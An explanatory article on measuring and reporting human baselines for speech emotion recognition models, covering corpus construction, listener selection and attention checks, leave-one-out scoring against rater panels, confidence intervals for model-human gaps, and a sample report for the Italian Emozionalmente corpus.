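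Studies with fewer corpora have similar problems. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests three audio language models with four emotions on RAVDESS and IEMOCAP and eight on MSP-Podcast, so the chance level is 25% for the first two corpora and 12.5% for the third. The RAVDESS test set has 112 clips from four actors, and the MSP-Podcast test set has 35,528 clips.

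### Unacted speech: MSP-Podcast

Researchers often contrast acted corpora with MSP-Podcast, whose clips come from real podcasts. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes its final release, which has 267,905 clips of about 3 to 11 seconds from more than 3,600 speakers. At least five raters judged each clip, and the usual label is the emotion that got the most votes. For 18% of the clips, no single emotion did. Nobody told the speakers what to express, so the corpus has no intended emotions from which to calculate a human recognition rate, and only agreement between raters can be measured.

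Most podcast speech sounds neutral. To find enough emotional clips, the makers searched millions of candidates with emotion recognition models, some of them trained on CREMA-D and IEMOCAP. Critics pointed out that this could bias the selection towards speech that such models recognise. Busso and colleagues therefore built one test set without the search and another with equal numbers of clips for each of eight emotions. They trained WavLM, a pretrained speech model, on the corpus and scored it on these two sets and the existing one.

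| Test set | How the makers chose the clips | Clips | Kappa | WavLM's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models searched for emotional speech | 46,294 | 0.41 | 29.7% |
| 2 | All usable clips from 117 podcasts | 14,822 | 0.29 | 20.6% |
| 3 | 400 clips for each of eight emotions | 3,200 | 0.51 | 35.6% |

The language, type of recording, rating procedure and model are the same in all three rows, but the score ranges from 21% to 36%. If the rows were three corpora from different makers, a reader would probably look for an explanation in the speakers or their culture.

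Accuracy can also make the model look worse than it is. Always answering "neutral" would be right on 58% of the clips in the second set that have one of the eight labels, but its macro-F1 would be about 9%. WavLM was right on only 28% of those clips, presumably because its training gave extra weight to examples it did poorly on, which pushed it towards the rarer emotions.

Keesing and colleagues' support vector machine, a far simpler model than WavLM, reached a UAR of 65.0% on CREMA-D. WavLM's UAR on the third test set was 37.3%, which is also its accuracy because the emotions are balanced. Natural expression is probably harder to recognise, but CREMA-D also has six emotions instead of eight, and its labels come from the actors' instructions. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much harder natural speech is to recognise.

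### When a gap is evidence about the model

A gap between a model's scores on two sets of clips is most informative when the sets differ in only one respect. The ESD corpus, which has an English half and a Mandarin half, comes close to differing only in language. Its 20 speakers each say 350 sentences in the same five emotions, recorded under the same procedure. If a model scored 90% on the English half and 70% on the Mandarin half, and people did equally well on both, the model would very likely be worse at recognizing emotion in Mandarin. Li and colleagues use TESS to make a similar comparison between voices, training on one actress and testing on the other, who says the same sentences.

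The drop from 59.8% to 46.6% on THAI-SER's Zoom recordings is good evidence for the same reason. The emotions, scripted sentences and rating procedure are the same as in the studio, so the network probably has trouble with compressed sound and noisy rooms. But the actors are different, and human accuracy on the same Zoom clips would show how much of the drop also occurs in people.

A gap between a model's scores is also informative if people show the opposite gap. Tawfik and colleagues' model got 71.9% of CREMA-D's angry, happy and sad clips right and 62.1% of the neutral, disgusted and fearful ones. When raters only heard the voice, their panel label was right for about 34% of clips in the first group and 53% in the second. So listeners don't share the model's difficulty with the second group, although their habit of answering "neutral" explains part of their success there.

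Where no human accuracy rate exists, comparing two models on both corpora can help explain a low score. Keesing and colleagues ran one convolutional network with different versions of its input. On CREMA-D, the version with variable-length input and 40 frequency bands scored 66.6%, while the version with a fixed five seconds and 240 bands scored 63.4%. On RAVDESS, the first version scored 32.5% and the second 60.0%. Because the second version did well on the same clips, the first version's low score on RAVDESS must come at least partly from its input or training, not only from the difficulty of the corpus.

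Comparing languages requires several corpora for each one. In Phukan and colleagues' results, the classifiers trained elsewhere average 11 points lower on CREMA-D than on RAVDESS, though both are in North American English. RAVDESS and the German EmoDB are also 11 points apart. With only one corpus per language, a gap of that size could come entirely from how the clips were made.

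## Running and reporting a human baseline

A *human baseline* is a measurement of how well people do on a model's own test clips. The human accuracy rates published with a corpus are rarely human baselines. Corpus makers run listening tests to describe their clips, so the published rates cover the whole corpus and follow the makers' own rules. To claim that a model is better than people, an evaluator has to recalculate the human rate from the original votes on the test clips or run a new listening test. Recalculating costs less and takes less planning, and individual votes are available for both CREMA-D and Emozionalmente.

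### Listeners, clips and response options

The choice of listeners determines what "human" means in the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, notes that developers sometimes claim a model is "above human average" without defining which humans. For emotional speech, a sensible default is adults who grew up with the language of the clips, because people recognise emotion better within their own cultural group. If the model will do a particular job, such as flagging angry callers, the people who do that job now are a better comparison.

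Evaluators should also publish how many people dropped out and why. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares people and models on questions about images, does this. Of the 188 people who passed its screening on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, 153 started and 120 finished acceptably. The main online analysis covers 100 of them, because the other 20 were part of a pilot.

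If the test set is small, listeners can judge all of it. Otherwise the evaluator draws a random sample within each combination of speaker and emotion. With 20 test speakers and six emotions, four clips from each combination make 480 clips. The evaluator should draw the sample before anyone looks at the model's answers, and should keep clips that have no panel label. *Audio System One Model* (2026) also uses a sample, because audio language models are slow to run. All systems answered the same 3,113 clips, balanced by speaker, and scores on the full 28,759 fell within the same intervals.

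Listeners then get the same file as the model, with the same cuts and loudness processing and no picture of the face. They should see the response options before the clip plays and be free to replay it, since a model has the whole clip and the list of options when it answers. Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions affect human accuracy on images. Their online participants got 66.9% right when an image appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people in the first condition and 6 in the second. The effect may differ for sound, but researchers should not assume that a single hearing and unlimited replays give the same human accuracy.

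The model and the listeners also have to choose from the same options. Kang and colleagues reduced every question to two options, then gave 192 of the questions to new participants with the original two to five options. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition. If listeners may answer "none of these", the model needs that option as well. If the scoring accepts calm for neutral, as it did for RAVDESS's raters, it has to do so for both the listeners and the model.

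The order of the options can bias a language model, and perhaps a tired listener. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), a study of five speech models, rotates four emotions through the four positions in the prompt. With human listeners, the evaluator can instead give each person a random order, but it must stay fixed during the session so that nobody clicks the wrong button from habit. The study also counts refusals and unclear replies as errors. The evaluator must then count a listener's skipped clips as errors too, or exclude such failures for both models and listeners.

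### Practice and attention checks

Listeners who haven't practised are a fair comparison for a language model used without training on the corpus, but hardly for a classifier trained on labelled clips. If a classifier was trained on 73 of CREMA-D's actors, for example, listeners could practise on 60 clips by the same actors, ten for each emotion, and see the intended emotion after each answer. They would then judge the test actors without feedback, since feedback would let them learn how those actors sound, which the classifier can't do.

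Giving practice to only half of the listeners, chosen at random, is worthwhile because the difference between the halves shows how much people gain from seeing labels. It therefore also suggests how much of the model's lead might come from having seen them. Comparing results from different rounds of a project is a poor substitute. The THAI-SER team added example sounds to its instructions between two pilots, and panel accuracy rose by five points. But the team also changed the entrance test, and with 350 clips in each pilot the rise could be chance.

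Some paid listeners click without listening, and the evaluator needs to find them without also removing attentive people who hear a clip differently from its maker. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* describes two checks. In the first, the tutorial video played an animal sound at a random point, and applicants later had to say which animal it was. Anyone paying attention can answer that, whatever they think anger sounds like. The second used clips with an obvious emotion and required annotators to agree with the directors, so it could also remove attentive people who heard those clips differently.

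Across six batches, the makers rejected 143 of 1,064 annotators, counting anyone who worked on several batches once for each. According to their table, 55 of the 143 failed only the check on obvious emotions. These people answered consistently when they heard the same clip twice, so at least some of them were probably listening carefully and disagreeing. Removing them may be defensible when labelling a corpus, but not when measuring a human baseline, because discarding people who give the "wrong" answers raises the human rate.

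Better checks don't involve emotion at all:

- A spoken instruction in place of a clip, such as "choose the third button".
- A repeated clip, on which a careless listener's answers will match no more often than chance. One mismatch proves nothing, because RAVDESS's raters changed about a quarter of their answers within twenty minutes.
- The response time. Someone who regularly answers before the clip could have finished hasn't heard it.

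Kang and colleagues excluded one participant for clicking through. That person's median response time was 0.1 seconds, compared with 1.8 to 8.6 seconds for everyone else. They also included eight attention checks. Of the 100 people in the main online study, 84 passed them all, and no one accepted failed more than two. The evaluator should set exclusion rules before collecting data, then report the human rate with and without the excluded listeners.

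Fatigue is a separate problem. THAI-SER limited each annotator to 30 tasks of ten clips per project, partly because people might recognise the improvised scenes and guess the emotion from the plot.

### How many ratings to collect

Suppose people recognise the average clip 60% of the time, and the rate varies between clips with a standard deviation of 30 points. For n clips with m ratings each, the variance of the measured human rate is

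0.09 / n + 0.15 / (n × m)

The first term comes from the choice of clips and the second from the individual answers. With 1,000 ratings in total, 100 clips with ten ratings each give a standard error of 3.2 points, and 500 clips with two ratings each give 1.8. More clips are therefore better than more ratings per clip for measuring how often one listener names the intended emotion, and more speakers are better still.

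Two listeners per clip are too few to form a panel, and estimating the highest score the labels allow takes ten or more. Five ratings per clip is a reasonable minimum for a test that has to serve both purposes, and ten is better. Each listener should hear clips from every test speaker, in equal numbers if possible. Otherwise a listener may look unusually good only because they heard the clearer actors.

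Random assignment doesn't guarantee this balance. Kang and colleagues prepared 96 versions of their session so that every item would appear in every condition, but the software assigned versions at random, and 12 versions went unused across 100 participants.

### Scoring people against a panel they don't belong to

If the label is the emotion the actor intended, scoring people is easy. They label the same clips as the model and are scored with the same metric, usually UAR. The label was set before any listener heard the clip, so no listener's answer can have influenced it.

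If the label is the panel's choice, each rater has helped to choose it, and scoring the rater against it gives credit for agreeing with oneself. Take five raters who each pick the commoner of two emotions with probability 0.7. All five agree on 17.0% of clips, they split four to one on 38.9%, and three to two on 44.1%. The average share of raters who match the panel's majority is

0.170 × 1 + 0.389 × 0.8 + 0.441 × 0.6 = 74.6%

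The same raters match only 63.5% of the labels set by a separate panel of five similar people, so counting their own votes toward the labels raises their score by 11 points. The effect is even larger for guessing, because five people tossing coins match their own majority 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected against a separate panel.

Hardly anyone can afford a second panel, so the usual solution is *leave-one-out scoring*. For each rater, the evaluator derives a panel label from the other raters' votes, breaking ties at random, and scores the rater against it. The evaluator then needs to score the model against the same reduced panels. Otherwise the model would be scored against labels from five people, and each rater against noisier labels from four. Here are the results for a model that always names the more common emotion.

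| Panel that sets the label | Rater | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, including the rater | 74.6% | 83.7% | 9.1 points |
| The other four | 61.4% | 78.4% | 17.0 points |
| Five different people | 63.5% | 83.7% | 20.2 points |

Scoring raters against their own panel hides more than half of the model's lead. It can also make a slightly better model appear worse than people, and exaggerate the gap when the model is worse.

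In the Emozionalmente vote counts, a listener matches the label of their own panel of five on 72.6% of clips. Leaving the listener's own vote out of the label lowers this to between 58% and 67%. The range is wide because the counts don't show how the two remaining votes fell when three listeners agreed. Small groups make the problem worse. When Kang and colleagues divided their responses into groups of one to four people, the median agreement within a group was 100%, which they warn reflects the small numbers. Without the division, it was between 75% and 86%.

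### The average listener, the best listener and the panel

"Human performance" can mean the accuracy of a typical person, the best person, or a group that votes, and a model can score above one and below another. In most uses, the model would replace one person's judgement, so the average listener is a sensible default comparison. A claim that the model recognizes emotion better than people can together should be tested against the voting group. The group's size has to be reported with its score, because five votes and fifty can give different answers.

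The best listener's accuracy is the hardest to measure because the highest score in a group is partly luck. If ten listeners are all exactly 60% accurate and each judges 100 clips, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 67.5%. The extra 7.5 points come entirely from luck. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best listener on half of the clips and reporting that person's score on the other half. Unless the paper makes a claim about exceptional listeners, it is simpler to omit the best listener's score and report how much the listeners vary.

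### An interval for the gap

Two clips by the same actor resemble each other, and so do two answers by the same listener. A formula that treats every clip and every rating as independent will therefore give an interval that is too narrow. For a test in which every listener hears every speaker, a simple correction starts from two lists of numbers. One has the model's lead over people for each speaker, and the other has each listener's accuracy. If s_S is the standard deviation of the first list, over S speakers, and s_R that of the second, over R listeners, then

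standard error = √(s_S² / S + s_R² / R)

This is a little too large, because the chance element in individual answers enters both terms, but that error is on the safe side.

Take a made-up test with 12 speakers, 80 clips from each, and ten ratings per clip from 96 listeners who each judge 100 clips. The model gets 67% right and people 60%. The model's lead for each speaker, in points, is

22, 20, 19, 13, 9, 8, 6, 4, 1, −3, −6, −9

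The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 10.2. Say the listeners' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is then

√(10.2² / 12 + 10² / 96) = √(8.7 + 1.0) = 3.1 points

With only 12 speakers, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20 instead of 1.96, based on the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. The interval is 7 ± 6.9 points, or 0.1 to 13.9, which barely excludes zero. Wrongly treating the 960 clips and 9,600 ratings as independent would have given 3.9 to 10.1, which looks like a comfortable lead.

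The two terms also show that money is better spent on more speakers than on more listeners. Doubling the number of listeners narrows the interval only from ±6.9 to ±6.7. Doubling the number of speakers narrows it to about ±4.8, even if the total stays at 9,600 ratings, with five per clip.

A *bootstrap* produces the interval without the formula. The evaluator draws speakers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test, does the same with listeners, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each time a speaker is drawn, all of their clips are included, which is how *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* treats CREMA-D's 91 speakers. Speakers and listeners should be drawn together, because resampling only one leaves out the variation in the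 other. Kang and colleagues resampled participants and items separately, so each of their intervals has this limitation, although for their easiest condition the two were almost identical, at 79.4% to 82.5% and 79.6% to 82.4%.

None of this accounts for randomness in training. If a second training run of the same model would score two points lower, the interval should reflect that, for instance by averaging the scores of several runs and widening the interval to include the variation between them.

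### What published baselines leave out

Kang and colleagues also checked how researchers report human baselines. They reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for questions about images, using a language model to find the relevant passages and verifying every entry by hand. Of these papers, 49 had a human baseline and 47 reported a human score, 28 of them without the number of participants. One paper stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution.

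Missing details about how a human baseline was run can hide large differences in accuracy. For V*, a test of finding small objects in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants, who couldn't zoom in, reached at most 60.6%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because Kang and colleagues used a sample of 96 items with two options each, but fewer options should have made the task easier. They note that poor documentation doesn't prove a study was careless, and that published scores like this one were mainly meant to show that people could solve the task. Their audit doesn't cover speech, but a paper that quotes a human rate for RAVDESS without saying which ratings it comes from has a similar problem.

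STREAM sets out what a report should contain. For a human baseline, developers have to state at least:

- how many people took part and what qualified them
- how well they did, in a statistic comparable with the model's
- how much time they had and what tools they could use

Full marks also require reporting how participants were recruited, what motivated them, how long they actually spent on a typical question, a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's. McCaslin and colleagues draw here on a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, which asks for rigour and transparency in human baselines. Citing it, they warn that small samples have often made baselines in machine learning noisy. They recommend a power calculation to work out beforehand how many participants are needed to detect a gap of a given size. They also note that evaluators sometimes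 shorten the human test to save money, and that the results may then no longer be comparable.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria partly or fully, and eight of them fully. Individual tests were documented much less thoroughly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria. The low marks are no surprise, since the three researchers had helped to write the standard and the reports came out before it. Their findings from filling the gaps are more useful.

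The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But on one test, about practical problems in virology, the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. A human score copied from another paper can therefore be misleading if the humans and the model took different versions of the test.

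### How TASTE arrived at 77%

Sometimes there is no right answer and too few raters for a simple human baseline. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to say which one in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. The best of 19 models matched that preference 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

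Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal answered one of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They scored them alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if, after the discussion, one researcher scored them at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the label.

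To estimate the human rate, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. For each proposal, they drew one of these two people's scores at random, then checked whether the label preferred the higher-scoring proposal in each pair. After they dropped ties, 85 of the 92 pairs remained, and the scores agreed with the label in 77% of them. This is leave-one-out scoring with an extra precaution, because people who have discussed a question no longer give independent answers. Speech researchers who let raters confer on difficult clips need the same precaution.

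The 77% human rate is less certain than it looks in a chart. The two scores in a comparison often come from different people, each with their own idea of what a 3 means, so the figure isn't any one person's accuracy. Baig and colleagues think mixing scorers makes the estimate slightly too low. In a post about the benchmark, they also give a more usual measure, 83%, based on only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. They had limited each proposal to ten appearances, and the human rate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82%, depending on which surplus pairs were dropped at random.

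The labels also come from a filtered set. Before discussion, and without the confidence filter, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, filtering for confidence raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a clear gap between scores raised it further. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels. With 85 pairs, sampling error alone gives the 77% a margin of about nine points, and the reuse of proposals makes the real margin wider.

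People probably do better than the models on this benchmark, because they come out ahead in every version of the estimate, but the size of their lead is much less certain. The fairest comparison may be with the 58% the best model got when scoring proposals one by one, since the human estimate rests on people doing the same. These calculations are possible because Baig and colleagues publish the range, the alternative measure and the rule for dropping pairs, and few human baselines are reported in as much detail.

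### Cost, and whether people are the right yardstick

STREAM accepts cost as a reason for having no human baseline, if the developers explain it and preferably estimate the amount. The cost can be prohibitive for tests that need virologists, but a laboratory that can train a speech model can usually afford raters for emotional speech. RAVDESS's raters each judged 298 files in about an hour, so the 9,600 ratings in the example above would take about 32 hours. At the $14 an hour that Kang and colleagues paid, that is about $450, plus the platform's fee and the time for practice and checks.

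The evidence is against replacing listeners with a model that imitates them, although that would be even cheaper. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under a stated viewing condition, such as a brief glimpse. The models' accuracy changed by at most three points between conditions, while people's changed by 14, and the predictions came no closer to the answers people gave under the stated condition.

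A more serious objection is that human accuracy is the wrong standard for judging models. Models passed CREMA-D's human rate of 40.9% long ago, and that figure doesn't help decide which of two models is better when one scores 69% and the other 80%. STREAM also allows developers to leave out a human baseline if weaker models already score far above experts. When the correct label is whatever the panel chose, a model that "beats people" is only predicting the panel's choice better than an individual member does.

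The objection holds for ranking models, where an evaluator can skip the listeners and spend the money on more test speakers. It fails for comparing corpora, because a low score needs a different explanation when the acting is unclear than when it is clear, and only listeners can tell which it is. Human accuracy is also a steadier reference than the latest model's score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model can look unremarkable beside a slightly older one while the absolute level keeps rising.

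A paper needs a human baseline if it mentions people in its claims or compares scores across corpora. Otherwise, it can include a sentence explaining why it has none and give another reference point, such as the score of a simple classifier that anyone can rerun.

### A sample report for Emozionalmente

For Emozionalmente, Giordano and colleagues trained small networks on top of three pretrained speech models and published enough figures to fill in most of a report. The intervals and the leave-one-out range below are calculated from those figures.

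| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | The emotion the speaker was told to express |
| Corpus | 6,902 acted clips by 431 speakers; 986 clips for each of seven emotions |
| Clips left out | None, so the 715 clips with tied votes count |
| Model's data | 4,142 clips for training, 1,380 for validation, 1,380 for testing, with no speaker in more than one part |
| Listeners | 829 people, who gave 34,510 ratings, about 42 each |
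| Clips the listeners judged | All 6,902, of which the model's test clips are a fifth |
| Agreement between listeners | Krippendorff's alpha 0.476 |
| Single listener | 66.4% (65.3 to 67.5) |
| Panel of five | 79.1% (78.1 to 80.1), ties settled by a fixed rule |
| Model | UAR 82.5% (80.5 to 84.5); standard deviation over five training runs 0.9 points |
| Model's lead over a single listener | 16.1 points (13.8 to 18.4) |
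| Model's lead over the panel | 3.4 points (1.2 to 5.6) |
| Scores against the panel label | Model trained on panel labels, UAR 74.6%; single listener, accuracy 58% to 67% with their own vote left out |

Every emotion has the same number of clips and every clip has the same number of ratings, so the listeners' accuracy against the intended emotion is also their UAR. The two scores in the last row aren't on the same scale, because the panel labels are unevenly spread across the emotions.

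The intervals are too narrow because they treat clips as independent, and each speaker has about 16 clips. If the results for two clips by the same speaker correlate at 0.1, which is a guess, the standard errors grow by a factor of √(1 + 15 × 0.1), or about 1.6. The interval for the model's lead over the panel then runs from −0.1 to 6.9 points. The model was also chosen from 63 configurations by its test score, which inflates that score by an unknown amount. Its lead over a single listener is easily large enough to remain after both corrections, but its lead over the panel may not be.

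Two additions would improve the report with very little work. The individual votes are public, so an evaluator can recalculate the human rates on just the 1,380 test clips, speaker by speaker, and use the formula for the gap. The makers' account of the listening test should supply the entries missing from the table, namely how they found the 829 listeners, what they paid them, and whether listeners could practise or replay a clip.

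Until then, a fair summary for an abstract would be: "The best of 63 classifiers reached a UAR of 82.5% for the intended emotion on acted Italian speech by speakers it had not trained on. Single listeners reached 66.4% and panels of five reached 79.1% on a larger set of clips that includes the test set. Chance and model selection could produce a lead as large as the classifier's lead over the panels."
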